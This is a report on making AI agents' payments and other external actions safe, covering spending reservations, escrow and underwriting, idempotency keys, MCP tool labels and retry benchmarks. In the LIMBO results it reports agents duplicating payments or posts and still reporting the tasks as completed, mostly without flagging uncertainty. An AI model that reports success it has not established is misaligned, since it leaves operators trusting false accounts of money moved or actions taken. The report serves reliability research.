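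| Payment A succeeds | €200 | €700 |
| The provider rejects payment B, and the gate returns its €500 | €700 | €700 |
| Payment C reserves €500 | €200 | €700 |

The gate needs to lock the budget only while subtracting an amount, so A and B can run at the same time.

In O'Neil's database, a transaction that aborts has no effect, but a payment that times out may still go through. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, show how returning a reserved amount to the budget too early can lead to overspending. Suppose workers A and B may each make one payment. B makes its payment. A sends its own but receives no reply, so the system returns A's share to the budget. B spends that share on a second payment, and then A's payment completes, so the workers have made three payments on a budget for two.

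Zhu and Wang therefore keep the amount reserved until authenticated evidence establishes the outcome, or write it off permanently. *Agent libOS* (2026), a runtime system for agents, charges the maximum reserved amount if it has no better measurement. *TrustBound* (2026), a payment system for agents, follows a similar rule. If one task has reserved $300 of a $500 travel budget, ending the task doesn't free the $300, because the money may already be on its way. This caution can leave money stuck. If one payment in 200 gets no reply, the invoice firm would tie up about €500 of a fixed budget every week until someone investigated.

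*Proof-Carrying Contracts* likewise requires the system to reserve the amount before it issues the payment instruction. If the system recorded spending only when a receipt arrived, the total would omit payments already under way.

Reservation also protects a budget that several agents share, which separate limits for each agent can't do. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026) proves that the total stays within a task's budget if each agent checks and reserves its amount in one indivisible step. The proof covers a single task, so a firm that runs several tasks at once also needs a combined budget for them.

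Alternatively, the firm can divide the money beforehand. In *Concordat* (2026), a framework for agents that hand work to one another, an agent that gives another an allowance has that amount deducted from its own budget. An early version accepted negative allowances, so an agent could have handed over −€1,000 and added €1,000 to its own budget. Zhu and Wang show that agents that lose contact with one another can keep spending safely only from shares assigned in advance.

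However, dividing the money can leave it unused. When Khan split the 60 units equally, each worker received 20, less than the 31 it had to reserve, so no worker could make a call. Khan's default estimation method reserved four to six times what the calls actually cost. The invoice firm has less of this problem because it usually knows the exact amount of a payment before sending it.

### What these limits miss

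The loss formula assumes that one request has one effect of at most *m*. But a payment file with 40 transfers may reach the provider as one request. If the gate checks each transfer against the €1,000 limit but counts the file as one request, that request can move €40,000 unless a cap on the total stops it. Deletions can be worse: a single request erased PocketOS's production database, and a rate limit would not have prevented it.

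Attackers can also split payments. If the clerk reviews only payments of €2,000 or more to known suppliers, a dishonest supplier can submit twelve invoices of €1,900 and collect €22,800 in a day without review. A supplier who submits a false €500 invoice every working day stays far below the daily cap and collects €30,000 in 60 working days. A monthly limit for each supplier would reduce the loss if the supplier can't register under several names. Cardholders can similarly spread spending across several cards, which Stripe addresses by letting customers set one limit across all of a cardholder's cards.

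Some limits restrict an agent's activity without restricting what it spends. Khan tested five existing arrangements on a task that made agents retry repeatedly. Three capped the number of steps or turns, and the other two added up costs only after each call. All five exceeded the spending cap in every run. A payment approval can also understate the final charge. In one of Stripe's examples, a business obtains approval for $75 and then collects $92. A subscription is riskier still, because an agent that accepts a €10 trial may commit the firm to a year of fees. Wei and Xiong therefore argue for defining an agent's authority by the effects it may have, such as spending money or disclosing data, instead of by the tools it may use.

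Spending caps don't limit the damage from a data leak. The agent can email the firm's list of supplier bank accounts to an outsider in one message without spending anything. The gate can restrict the number of recipients or records per message, but the harm depends on whose details leak and what the recipient does with them.

### Escrow, collateral and underwriting

A firm that hires an outside agent service can arrange in advance who will pay for a loss. The Agentic Risk Standard is a proposal for such arrangements. Hua, Peng and colleagues (2026) set it out in detail in *Quantifying Trust*, and two of them work for t54.ai, the start-up that hosts the standard's code. Lichtenberg (2026) reported on the proposal for *Fortune* in *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?* Hua told *Fortune* that "probability is not a guarantee", meaning that users of a safer model still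 have no claim to compensation when it fails.

The proposal combines three older financial arrangements. In commercial *escrow*, a third party holds money until the parties meet an agreed condition. (O'Neil borrowed the word from banking for his database method.) *Collateral* is money that the agent service pledges and may forfeit if it fails. In *underwriting*, another company agrees to cover certain losses in exchange for a premium.

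Escrow is enough when the customer risks only the service fee, as with an agent that prepares slides. An agent that exchanges currency needs the customer's money before anyone can check the result. The standard therefore treats the fee separately from the *principal*, the money the agent works with. Hua and colleagues illustrate it with a customer, Andy, who wants to exchange $10 for Canadian dollars:

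1. Andy and the agent service sign an agreement, and a $2 fee goes into escrow.
2. An underwriter offers cover for a $0.20 premium and requires the service to post $1 of collateral.
3. Andy pays the premium and the service posts the collateral. After the required approvals, the settlement system releases the $10.
4. The service exchanges the money and submits the bank's receipt, which an evaluator compares with the agreement.
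5. If the exchange succeeded, the service receives its fee and gets its collateral back. If it failed, Andy gets the fee back. If the policy covers the failure, he can also claim his loss up to the policy's limit, and the service may forfeit its collateral.

The policy pays for a loss only up to its limit, so the invoice firm would have to match that limit to its other controls. A cap of €25,000 per calendar day still allows a €50,000 loss around midnight, and a policy that pays at most €25,000 would leave half of that loss uncovered.

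If the underwriter declines, Andy rejects the premium or the service refuses to post collateral, Andy can still go ahead by signing an override. He then bears any loss of the principal himself. A firm that routinely lets its staff sign overrides would not be protected by the standard, even if it completed all the paperwork.

Hua and colleagues tested the idea on 5,000 simulated jobs with an average failure risk of 15%, a figure they didn't derive from real markets. When premiums only matched expected losses, users' average loss fell by 61%, but the underwriter became insolvent. Doubling the premiums kept it solvent but cut the reduction in losses to 24%, because the share of insured jobs fell from about 45% to 13%. A 10% surcharge was enough to keep the underwriter solvent in that simulation.

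Underestimating the risk lowered premiums, which attracted more customers. Users' losses fell by as much as 91%, but the underwriter's deficit grew to more than 67,000. The simulation pays every covered claim in full even after the underwriter has run out of money. Real customers of an insolvent underwriter might receive little or nothing, so they couldn't count on a 91% reduction in losses.

Hua and colleagues see pricing the risk as the main obstacle, harder than building the settlement system. They also note that privacy violations and psychological harm have no agreed monetary value, so a policy covering a leak of suppliers' bank details would have to set the payout in advance.

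## What an external service must offer for stronger guarantees

Insurance can repay the firm for a duplicate payment, but only the payment provider can recognise the second request as a repeat and ignore it. Suppose the gate saves its request to pay invoice 117, sends it and then loses the connection. The saved copy shows what the gate sent but not whether the provider paid, and it doesn't help the provider tell a repeat from a new payment. Zhu and colleagues point out that a sender's own record can't make up for a missing record at the receiver.

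### What happened and what the sender observed

*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) describes an agent's task as a history that separates events in the outside world from the sender's observations of them. A payment either happened or didn't, but the sender's observation of it can be "confirmed", "failed" or "unknown". The table applies this distinction to two possible histories of one payment.

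| | The reply got lost | The request got lost |
|---|---|---|
| What the firm did | Sent a request for €500 | Sent a request for €500 |
| What happened | The supplier received €500 | Nothing |
| What the firm observed | No reply, so the outcome is unknown | No reply, so the outcome is unknown |

When a firm sends a payment request and gets no reply, its software can't determine whether the request or the reply was lost. Sending the payment again would pay twice if the reply was lost, and not sending it again would leave the payment unmade if the request was lost. A reliable status report from the provider would solve this problem, which the firm can't solve by improving its own software.

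A task ends when the agent *commits* it, declaring it done, or *aborts* it. Trofimov and Novikov call an execution safe if the effects that survive match how the task ended. In their example, an agent has €1,500 for a trip and books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. Both bookings succeed but total €1,600, so the agent aborts the trip and cancels the hotel. The flight is non-refundable, so the traveller is left with a €900 ticket for a trip that won't happen, even though every call worked correctly.

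### Eight anomalies

Trofimov and Novikov list eight ways in which effects can fail to fit the outcome of a task.

| Anomaly | Example | Missing capability |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicated effect | The firm gets no reply, sends the payment again and pays twice | Recognising repeats of the same operation |
| Missing committed effect | The firm gets no reply and marks the invoice as paid, but no payment happened | A final status; for several required effects, a way to complete them together |
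| Orphaned compensation | The firm gets no reply and requests a refund of a payment that may never have happened | A final status before compensating, or a refund command that checks for itself |
| Uncompensated residue | An agent abandons a trip after buying a non-refundable ticket | Cancellation, or a provisional hold |
| Premature externalisation | An agent sends a job offer before the manager has approved it, and the manager refuses | A test without effect, or a provisional hold |
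| Contaminated speculation | One agent reserves a room, another sends invitations naming it, and the first cancels the reservation | Stable identifiers that reveal the dependency, and a way to delay the invitations |
| Conflicting externalisation | Two agents publish different versions of the same document | Ordering of conflicting actions |
| Phantom compensation | The firm cancels a payment, but the supplier has already shipped goods because of the notice | Control over who can see an effect before it is final |

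Duplicated effects, missing effects and orphaned compensation all begin when the sender doesn't know whether a request took effect. The sender can repeat the request, carry on as if it had worked or try to undo it, and any of these may be a mistake. An unconditional refund at that point counts as an anomaly even if it turns out to be needed, because the sender was guessing.

Some of the patterns are acceptable in certain tasks. An agent that negotiates a price has to send an offer before it learns the other side's reaction, so it can't wait until everything is settled. Trofimov and Novikov therefore treat a premature effect as a violation only where the firm has chosen to prohibit it.

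The list has not been proved complete, and it excludes bad decisions and security violations by design. A provider with every capability in the table would pay an invoice exactly once and report the result accurately, even if the invoice was forged.

### What each capability does

**Recognising repeats.** *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) proposes requiring idempotency keys for every tool that changes something. The key comes from selected input fields, and by default, a repeat within 24 hours returns the first call's result. If the key covers only the supplier and the amount, the service will ignore the second of two genuine €500 invoices that arrive from the same supplier on the same day. If it includes the invoice number exactly as the agent wrote it, two spellings of the same number will produce different keys. A Friday request repeated on Monday falls outside the default window.

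The provider must be able to report a final status, meaning whether the effect occurred and not just whether it accepted the request. When Railway replied `true` to a deletion it had queued, it confirmed only that it had accepted the request. A "not found" answer isn't final either if the provider might still execute a delayed request.

**Quotes and test runs without side effects.** Quotes of €900 and €700 would have let the travel agent discover the budget problem before buying anything. A quote helps only if the price stays valid until the agent books. Test results can also become outdated, because a payment that passes a test at 10:00 may fail at 10:05 if the balance has changed.

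A provider can hold an action provisionally, for example by reserving a seat and completing the sale only when the agent confirms. It has to state when the hold expires, who can see it and how to release it.

**Cancelling.** A useful contract specifies the command that cancels a request, the information that command needs and what counts as success. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) adds the compensating command to a tool's description so that an agent's software can find it. For a payment, the safest cancelling command checks whether the payment happened and refunds it only if it did, so the firm can call the command without knowing whether the payment went through.

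To handle conflicting actions, the provider can process changes to a shared record one at a time and refuse any change based on an outdated version. These rules must cover every change to the record, because instructions to one agent don't bind another.

**Controlling visibility.** A supplier portal could hide a payment notice until the payment is final. It has to hide the notice from the start, because a later correction can't undo what the supplier has already done in response.

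### Repeating an action and changing the order

An action is *idempotent* if doing it twice has the same result as doing it once. Two actions *commute* if their order makes no difference. Trofimov and Novikov use "increment" and "delete" to show that neither property implies the other.

| Action | If the service carries it out twice | If another action comes before it instead of after it |
|---|---|---|
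| Add €50 to a balance of €100 | The balance is €200 instead of €150 | Adding €50 and €20 gives €170 in either order |
| Delete a supplier's record | The record is gone, as after one deletion | Saving the record and then deleting it leaves nothing, but deleting it and then saving it leaves a record |

An idempotency key would fix the first problem by letting the service ignore the second €50 request. It would not fix the deletion, because the save and the delete are both genuine requests. So a label marking deletion as safe to repeat doesn't guarantee that two agents can safely work on the same record at once.

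Whether actions commute can also depend on the current state. If an account holds €1,000, withdrawals of €500 and €400 both succeed in either order. If it holds €700, only the first to arrive succeeds. The provider would have to declare whether the pair of operations commutes given the account's current state, since commutativity is not a property of either operation alone.

### Four limits on what a sender can guarantee

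Trofimov and Novikov identify four limits for senders that know a service only through its ordinary calls:

1. After an unknown outcome, no procedure can both settle the task and guarantee that its effects are correct, unless the provider offers an authoritative way to establish the outcome.
2. If irreversible effects conflict and nothing has controlled their order, no general method can repair the result.
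3. Once an outsider has reacted to an effect, cancelling the effect doesn't cancel the reaction.
4. The sender can't ensure that several irreversible effects at different providers either all happen or all fail to happen.

They derive these from their definitions and from older work on databases, and leave formal proofs for later.

To see why the second limit holds, suppose two departments each have an agent revising the same draft contract with supplier K. One agent changes the payment terms and the other the delivery date. Each sends K its complete text as a binding offer that replaces any earlier offer. K signs the last one to arrive, so the contract contains only that agent's change. If the agents had worked one after the other, the second would have started from the first one's text, and the contract would contain both changes.

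The firm can't withdraw the signed version to add the missing change and send the contract again, because K's signature is binding. K may agree to an amendment, which would be a good solution in this case, but the firm can't rely on it. The limit rules out a general method that would restore the result of an orderly sequence for every service and every set of actions, though individual remedies like this one remain possible.

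The firm can still prevent the conflict by sending both agents' offers through one gate, which makes the second agent start from the first agent's text. The firm's gate cannot control an agent that belongs to another company, so in that case the service that receives both changes has to order them or reject the outdated one.

The fourth limit applies to a trip that needs a non-refundable flight and a non-refundable hotel room. Even if the agent sends both requests at the same moment, either sale can go through without the other. If the airline sells the ticket but the hotel is full, the agent can either commit a trip that lacks a room or abort and leave the firm with the ticket. The firm could use a detailed log to see exactly what went wrong, but the log wouldn't get it a room or a refund.

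The two companies can solve this by making promises before either sale becomes final:

1. The agent asks the airline and the hotel to prepare. Each reserves what it is selling and promises to complete the sale on request, even if its own computers crash in the meantime.
2. If both promise, the agent permanently records the decision to buy and tells both to complete. If either refuses, the agent tells both to release their reservations.
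3. After a crash, the agent reads the recorded decision and repeats its messages until both companies have acted on them.

This requires the airline to keep the seat off sale until it hears from the agent, which may take a long time if the agent has crashed. An airline would reasonably set an expiry time, but expiring holds only make a half-booked trip less likely and don't rule it out. Suppose both holds end at 10:30. The airline receives the agent's confirmation at 10:29 and sells the ticket, but the hotel receives its confirmation at 10:31, after it has released the room.

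The agent can often avoid the limit by making only one irreversible purchase and leaving it until last. It could book a room with free cancellation, buy the flight, and cancel the room if the airline refuses. That depends on finding a hotel that offers free cancellation.

### What tools declare in practice

MCP, the common standard for connecting agents to tools, has four optional labels for a tool's behaviour. They indicate whether the tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe and whether it deals with outside parties. A server can label a tool as read-only even if the tool deletes files. According to Model Context Protocol (2026), the software that connects an agent to its tools should assume the worst about an unlabelled tool and must not rely on labels from untrusted servers.

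Trofimov and Novikov took a snapshot of the official MCP registry on 27 July 2026 and found 18,688 distinct servers. They excluded 9,454 that had no remote address, because checking those would have meant running their code. Of the 9,234 they contacted, 4,838 returned at least one tool, for a total of 98,291 tools. Almost all the others failed to connect. The researchers read the tools' descriptions but did not call the tools, so the census covers what reachable servers declare and does not test how the tools behave.

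The share of tools with at least one label was 74.0%, but one publisher supplied 44,227 of all the tools (45.0%) and had set all four labels on each. Without that publisher, the share falls to 52.8%. Labels may be even rarer than that. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026), a smaller study, examined 195 running servers with 2,766 tools and found no labels on 58.8% of the tools. Each server with tools had labels on either all of them or none, which suggests that labelling depends more on the developer's habits than on the risk of a particular tool.

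Many of the labels also carry little information. The destructiveness label appeared on 65.8% of the tools in the census, but it means nothing on a tool that only reads. Only 12.9% of the tools had one that applied, and 3.1% were labeled destructive. Excluding the dominant publisher barely changes these last two figures.

Complete labelling wouldn't solve the problem either, because the labels can't fully express any of the capabilities needed to prevent the eight anomalies. The label for safe repetition comes closest, but it has no field for an idempotency key. A payment tool can accept a key as an ordinary input, but the agent's software then has to account for how that tool uses it.

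The MCP maintainers keep the labels weak deliberately. They think a proposed label that is useful only when it's true amounts to a contract, which something stronger than a label should enforce. That is sensible, but MCP has no standard contract of this kind for payments or bookings.

### What later versions of MCP changed

The MCP revision of 28 July 2026, published the day after the census snapshot, didn't add the missing contract, and it requires more care with retries. According to the changelog from Model Context Protocol (2026), if the connection breaks during a call, the agent's software must resend the call as a new request with a new ID, so the request ID can't serve as an idempotency key. If the payment has already gone through and the tool has no key of its own, resending the call could pay the supplier twice.

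*Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), a security guide from the US National Security Agency, warned in May that MCP doesn't directly enforce idempotency and leaves it to the client side, where developers may overlook it. The warning is fair, but even a careful client can only supply an idempotency key, and the service must store the key and act on it.

The same revision moved long-running tasks into an optional extension. Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* lets a server return a task ID instead of a result, and the agent's software can use the ID to check progress. The server must store the task before sending the ID, so the ID works as soon as it arrives. But if the ID gets lost on the way, the sender again doesn't know the outcome of its request.

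The extension's task statuses also don't reliably show whether a payment went through. "Completed" includes calls in which the tool reported an error. A server may mark an expired task as "failed" regardless of whether the payment went through, and may later delete the record. The server must acknowledge a request to cancel, but it doesn't have to stop the work. The invoice firm would therefore need to check the payment's status with the payment provider before deciding whether to pay again.

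The July revision makes it easier for a server to ask before acting. The server can respond to a call with a question, and the agent's software then repeats the call with the answer. In the release announcement from Model Context Protocol (2026), the database company Supabase welcomes this as a way to confirm the cost of a new project before creating it. This is close to a quote, but it is available only for tools whose developers choose to build it.

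The November roadmap from Model Context Protocol (2026) moves the next release from December 2026 to 30 March 2027. The roadmap's priorities include better handling of long-running work and agents' identities, but no standard for idempotency keys, compensation or provisional actions. It also allows work that it doesn't list.

### Services designed for agents

Providers could redesign their services instead of adding labels to existing ones, as *Tracking State Footprints* proposes (Mraz, Şerban and colleagues, 2027; published in October 2026, ahead of its journal volume). The paper argues that developers built most services for people who make a few deliberate requests, whereas agents send many requests in parallel and later abort, retry or compensate for many of the effects. The table lists the five proposed features and what each would require of a provider.

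| Proposed feature | What the provider would have to do |
|---|---|
| Accept an identifier for the whole task, pass it to other services and undo every effect linked to it | Keep records of those links and get its own suppliers to cooperate |
| Treat changes as tentative until the agent confirms them, or offer compensation | Keep seats, stock or money reserved, or bear the cost of reversals |
| Make a change only if the data the agent relied on is still current | Check the data and make the change in one step |
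| Declare whether each operation only reads, can safely repeat or can be undone, and by which command | Keep the declarations accurate when the service changes |
| Give parallel agents cheap private copies of the data | Store the copies and handle conflicts when agents merge them |

In the invoice firm's case, the payment request and the supplier notice could both carry the identifier "task 117". If the clerk discovered a forgery before the agent confirmed the task, the firm could cancel both at once. The identifiers would also nest, so the firm could cancel a sub-agent's part without cancelling the rest. But once the supplier has read the notice, the third limit applies.

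The paper's experiments support coordinating agents more than they support this design. Mraz and colleagues tested four coding tasks, and on one of them, a plan that respected the dependencies between agents' changes succeeded and ran 1.23 times as fast as doing everything in sequence. But code repositories already keep old versions and support merging, and the experiments didn't involve a service that would have had to add these features, such as an airline or a payment company.

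Tentative actions could be especially expensive for providers. Suppose a hotel has 20 rooms, and 40 agents an hour each hold a room for 30 minutes while comparing prices. On average, the holds cover 40 × 0.5 = 20 rooms, so the hotel has none left to sell. If only one agent in ten goes on to book, the hotel makes four sales an hour and turns away guests who would have paid immediately.

Shortening the holds to five minutes would help, because the same agents would then occupy about three rooms on average. But Mraz and colleagues expect agents' tasks to run for minutes or hours, and they leave open how a provider could cancel abandoned holds without also cancelling legitimate work. A five-minute limit would suit an agent that only compares prices, but it would cancel the booking of an agent that has to wait an hour for a manager's approval.

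## What to do when it is unknown whether a request took effect

At 10:04 the gate sends the payment provider a request to pay supplier K €500 for invoice 117, and 30 seconds later the connection times out. Either the request or the reply may have been lost. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) lists three other possibilities: the provider may still be processing the request, may have executed part of it, or may have executed it twice. A single payment can't go through in part, but a provider could pay 20 of the 40 suppliers in a payment file and then fail. A provider could execute a request twice if the network delivers it twice.

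The table shows how much K receives if the firm resends the request without an idempotency key, stops, waits or checks.

| What the provider did | Resend without a key | Stop and mark the invoice as paid | Wait ten minutes and do nothing else | Check at once and resend whatever is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never executed the request | €500 | Nothing | Nothing | €500 |
| Executed it, but the reply got lost | €1,000 | €500 | €500, but the firm doesn't know | €500 |
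| Is still processing it | €1,000 | €500, later | €500 once processing ends, but the firm doesn't know | €1,000 |
| Paid 20 suppliers in a file of 40 | 20 suppliers get paid twice | 20 suppliers stay unpaid | 20 suppliers stay unpaid | Everyone gets paid once |
| Executed it twice | €1,500 | €1,000 | €1,000 | €1,000, but the firm finds out |

Checking whether the first request took effect works best, but it fails while the provider is still processing that request or when the provider's records are out of date. If the provider's list of payments runs two minutes behind, a check at 10:05 finds nothing even though K already has the money, and the firm pays again.

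Resending a request without an idempotency key sometimes works by luck. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) therefore judges a retry by what the agent could know at the time. It accepts a retry only if a valid idempotency key protects it, or if the evidence shows that the first request has not taken effect and no longer can. By this standard, a firm that resends without such a key or such evidence has made a mistake even if K receives only €500.

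### Why checking can't guarantee a single payment

Li proves that checking alone can't solve the problem when a request may still take effect later. Suppose a service accepts no idempotency keys and a request times out at time *t*₀. In one possible world, the service never executes the request. In the other, it executes the request after a delay δ. New effects take up to λ to appear in the service's records, and the sender's recovery policy can act only on what the sender observes. Proposition 1 then states:

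If the policy always completes the task in the first world within time *T*, it always causes a duplicate in the second world when δ > *T* + λ.

In the first world, only a second request can complete the task, so the policy must send one by *t*₀ + *T*. In the second world, every check up to that moment returns the same result as in the first, because the original request hasn't taken effect yet. The policy therefore sends a second request there too, and the service later executes both.

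Suppose the gate checks every minute, finds nothing and pays again at 10:14. If the provider takes 15 minutes to execute the first request, K receives another €500 at 10:19. Neither checking every second nor using a more capable model would prevent this, because the provider's records show nothing before then. The gate could avoid the duplicate by never resending, but then K would stay unpaid whenever the first request failed to arrive.

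If the provider guarantees that it will execute every request within a time Δ or not at all, the firm can wait until *t*₀ + Δ + λ, check once, and safely resend if it finds nothing. Li notes that few APIs document such a limit.

### Why an idempotency key can

Proposition 2 covers the policy of resending a request with the same key until the service acknowledges it. Li proves that this leads to exactly one execution in all five cases if the service executes each key at most once, returns the original result for repeats, and resumes an interrupted batch where it stopped. Every copy of the request carries the same key, including a delayed original and one that the network delivers twice, so at most one copy takes effect. The sender keeps resending until it receives an acknowledgement, so at least one does.

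A sender can get either half of this guarantee without a key. AWS's *REL04-BP04 Make mutating operations idempotent* explains that sending a request once gives at most one execution, and that repeating it until confirmation arrives gives at least one. In an AWS code example, a workflow turns off retries for a step that charges a card. This prevents a retry from charging the customer again, but if the request never arrived, the customer isn't charged at all.

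The proof also assumes that an acknowledgement eventually arrives, and Stripe's older API (v1) doesn't always provide one. According to Stripe's *Advanced error handling*, an operation may have had effects even if the reply is a 500 error. While Stripe stores that reply, each retry with the same key returns the same error, so the firm has to look for the payment in Stripe's records. Stripe's *API v2 overview* describes a newer design that is closer to the one in the proof. It retries failed work under the same key and returns an updated result.

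### Handling a key from approval to expiry

The key should identify the payment that the clerk approved, so that every attempt to make that payment carries the same key. The invoice firm could compute it from a secret, the supplier, the invoice number and the instalment:

key = HMAC(secret, "supplier K, INV117, instalment 1")

The key stays the same if the first approval expires and the clerk approves the payment again. A key based on the approval's digest would change, because the digest covers the expiry time, and the provider could then pay twice. The secret makes the key hard to guess. Jena, Dalal and Tishkin (2026), in *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field*, warn that attackers who work out other customers' keys may be able to retrieve those customers' stored replies.

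Including the time of sending in the key causes a similar problem. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) proposes a key computed from the agent's identity, the type of action, its content and a block of time. If each block lasts an hour, a request sent at 10:59 and its retry at 11:01 have different keys.

The gate must save the key, the exact request and the time of the first attempt before it sends anything. If it sent the request under a random key and crashed before saving that key, it might pay again under a new key after restarting. Stripe tells developers to store the key themselves if retries may continue after a restart.

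Every retry must then use the saved key, because a new key could start a second payment. If Stripe replies with error 409 because the first request is still running, the gate should wait and repeat the same request with the saved key.

The gate's ordinary code should attach the key, because a model may pick the wrong one. Liu and colleagues gave three models the valid key, the rules for using it, and an invalid key. GPT-5.6 Luna, running without reasoning, retried with the valid key in only 10 of 40 decisions when the invalid key was labeled "Candidate recovery key" in the prompt, compared with 39 of 40 when it was labeled "Alternative key string". GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra used the valid key every time.

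Providers store idempotency keys for different periods. Nuvei's *idempotency support* specifies 15 minutes, after which the same key starts a new operation. Stripe's *Idempotent requests* specifies at least 24 hours for v1, while v2 recognises repeats for 30 days. Amazon Pay stores keys indefinitely. A gate that waits 20 minutes before retrying would be safe with Stripe but could pay twice through Nuvei. If a v1 request still has no answer after 24 hours, Stripe advises against retrying with either the old key or a new one. The firm should instead look up the payment, and contact support if that doesn't show whether it went through.

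The provider should also reject a known key that arrives with changed details. Suppose the clerk corrects invoice 117 to €550 while the outcome of the €500 request is unknown. Under the draft standard by Jena and colleagues, the provider can compare a fingerprint of the new request with the stored one and reply with error 422 if they differ. The gate must then establish that the €500 payment failed and can no longer go through before it creates a new key, or K might receive €1,050. The draft also lets providers compute the fingerprint from selected fields. If a provider left out the amount, it might return the old success reply, and the firm would wrongly conclude that K had received €550.

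Some services ignore the idempotency key, and Jena and colleagues caution that a sender can't assume a service honors it without prior knowledge. The firm can test its provider by sending a €1 payment to its own account twice with the same key and checking that only one payment arrives.

### What agents do after a timeout

Li built LIMBO to measure how agents handle unknown outcomes. It simulates six services, for social media posts, billing, support tickets, email, databases and software deployment. Agents carried out tasks such as charging customers or announcing a release while the simulator injected one of 12 kinds of fault, or none. A ledger recorded every effect, and an extra charge counted as a duplicate even if the agent later refunded it. The study covered 25,930 episodes with nine models and three production harnesses (GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes and Codex CLI), the programs that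 connect a model to its tools.

When a reply was lost, the six strongest models usually checked before retrying, and they caused a duplicate in only 0.5% of episodes. When the request was still in progress, the same behaviour led to duplicates in 56% of episodes. In one of these, Claude Opus 5.5 got a timeout while posting an announcement on LinkedIn, looked at the recent posts, found nothing and posted again. The original post appeared 90 seconds after the first attempt, and the model reported the task as completed.

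When the network delivered a request twice, the duplicate rate was 74%. The agent received an ordinary success reply in these episodes, so it had no reason to check. Only a key sent with the first attempt could have prevented the duplicate.

These rates were measured after a deliberately injected fault, so they don't show how often duplicates occur in real services. If one payment in 200 gets no reply, the invoice firm has 25 unanswered payments in 125 working days. If five of them are still in progress when the agent checks, and it duplicates 56% of those, the firm overpays by about €1,400. The tasks may also have made agents unusually careful, because each ended with an instruction to do everything exactly once. When Li removed that instruction for six of the models, duplicates of requests still in progress rose from 58% to 71%.

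Being able to check whether a write took effect sometimes led to more duplicates. The strongest models duplicated about 30% of writes that they could check but that accepted no key, compared with 13% of writes that they had no way to check. They usually asked the simulated human operator when they couldn't check, but when they could, they trusted a result that omitted requests still in progress. *Verified Tool Calls* describes the remaining risk of checking before a retry as a small window, but LIMBO suggests that it is large when requests arrive late.

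Only two of the eleven kinds of write that could cause duplicates accepted a key in the original simulation. When Li changed the services so that all eleven did, agents attached keys in 98% of episodes with faults, and the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. The table gives the results by fault for the four models in this comparison.

| Fault | Duplicates with the original services | Duplicates when every such write accepts a key |
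|---|---|---|
| The reply got lost | 9% | 4% |
| An error message hid a successful request | 21% | 6% |
| The request was still in progress | 61% | 9% |
| The service executed part of a batch | 25% | 0% |
| The network delivered the request twice | 74% | 7% |

The duplicates that remained came from missing or changed keys. Among requests still in progress, none of the 432 retries with the original key caused a duplicate. When the first attempt had no key, 68% of the 56 retries caused one. The agent changed the key in two other cases, for example by adding "-retry1", and both caused duplicates. A gate that attaches one fixed key to each payment would prevent all of these errors.

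Waiting was a good substitute for keys only when the delay was short and predictable. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, waiting two minutes before checking gave the correct result in 99% of episodes. When delays varied between 40 seconds and two hours, waiting an hour gave the correct result in only 84%. Under the same varied delays, software that attached keys automatically was correct in 94% of episodes, and an episode took 1.5 simulated minutes instead of 50.

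Other safeguards made results worse. Automatic retries of failed requests lowered the share of correct episodes from 72% to 50%, because they ran before the model received notice of the timeout. Li also tested a safety layer that notified the model that the layer would check before any identical retry. With this layer, GPT-6 Sol asked the operator for help less often, and its rate of duplicating requests still in progress rose from 50% to 71%. The choice of harness made almost no difference.

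Agents reported success in 90% of the episodes in which they caused a duplicate, and in 80% they also listed nothing as uncertain. The invoice firm therefore shouldn't close an invoice just because its agent reports paying it.

### Blind retries and half-finished work

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) ran each task twice, once normally and once with a lost reply. Its main study used two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B, in 2,880 such pairs. The agents completed 83.54% of the normal runs. In the pairs where the normal run succeeded, they recovered from the lost reply only 46.72% of the time. Software that only repeated failed calls caused duplicates in 53.33% of its trials.

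Blind retries did no better in a follow-up to UndoBench with newer models, causing duplicates in 66% of trials with Gemini 3.8 Flash. In LIMBO, where the same model could decide whether to check first, it caused duplicates in 14% of episodes with lost replies, misleading errors or partly executed batches. The tasks differed, but this suggests that the high rate in UndoBench was due more to the retry software than to the model's judgement.

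Idempotency keys helped only where the service recognised them, and at first the services in only three of the 12 tested workflows did. When Sah and colleagues added support to all 12, the newer models' recovery rate rose from 33.20% to 97.24%, and there were no duplicates.

In the four workflows where a fault interrupted an operation with several steps, no agent using keys for individual calls recovered. Agents that checked before retrying recovered 26% of the time, all in one workflow. In another, a leftover lock file blocked further progress. A key can't clean up a half-finished step, even though it can stop a service from repeating one, so Proposition 2 has to assume that an interrupted batch resumes where it stopped.

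### Acting only when every possible state allows it

Zhu and colleagues propose a procedure called *evidence-guided recovery*. The software keeps a list of every state the provider could be in, given the evidence so far. After each reply, it removes the states that would have produced a different reply. It permits an action only if the action is safe in every remaining state. Probabilities can help it choose among safe actions, but a 99% chance that the first request never arrived doesn't make resending it safe.

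Suppose the provider for invoice 117 accepts no keys, keeps its records up to date, and executes each request within ten minutes or not at all.

| Time | Evidence | Possible states | Can the gate resend? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:05 | The request timed out | Never executed, already paid, or still in progress | No |
| 10:06 | The records show no payment | Never executed, or still in progress | No |
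| 10:15 | The records still show no payment | Never executed | Yes |

Without the ten-minute limit, the request might still be in progress at 10:15 or even the next day, so the gate could never safely resend it. If the provider breaks its promise and executes the request after 12 minutes, the procedure allows a duplicate because the list of possible states no longer includes the true one.

The software declares a task complete only if the goal holds in every possible state and will still hold after all accepted requests have finished. As a result, it can fail to declare a finished task complete. In one of the paper's test cases, the effect had already happened, but the provider offered no query that could confirm it.

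Zhu and colleagues tested the procedure with two small models, gpt-oss-20b and GLM-4.7-Flash. Each model ran twice on each of 29 hidden states, for a total of 58 pairs of runs. In both runs, the model received the evidence and a safety check blocked unsafe actions. In one of the two, the model also received a planning program's recommendation for the next step. The models reached 30 certified completions with the recommendations and 9 without them, and every case that succeeded without them also succeeded with them. The models proposed 123 unsafe actions with the recommendations and 317 without them, and the safety check blocked them all.

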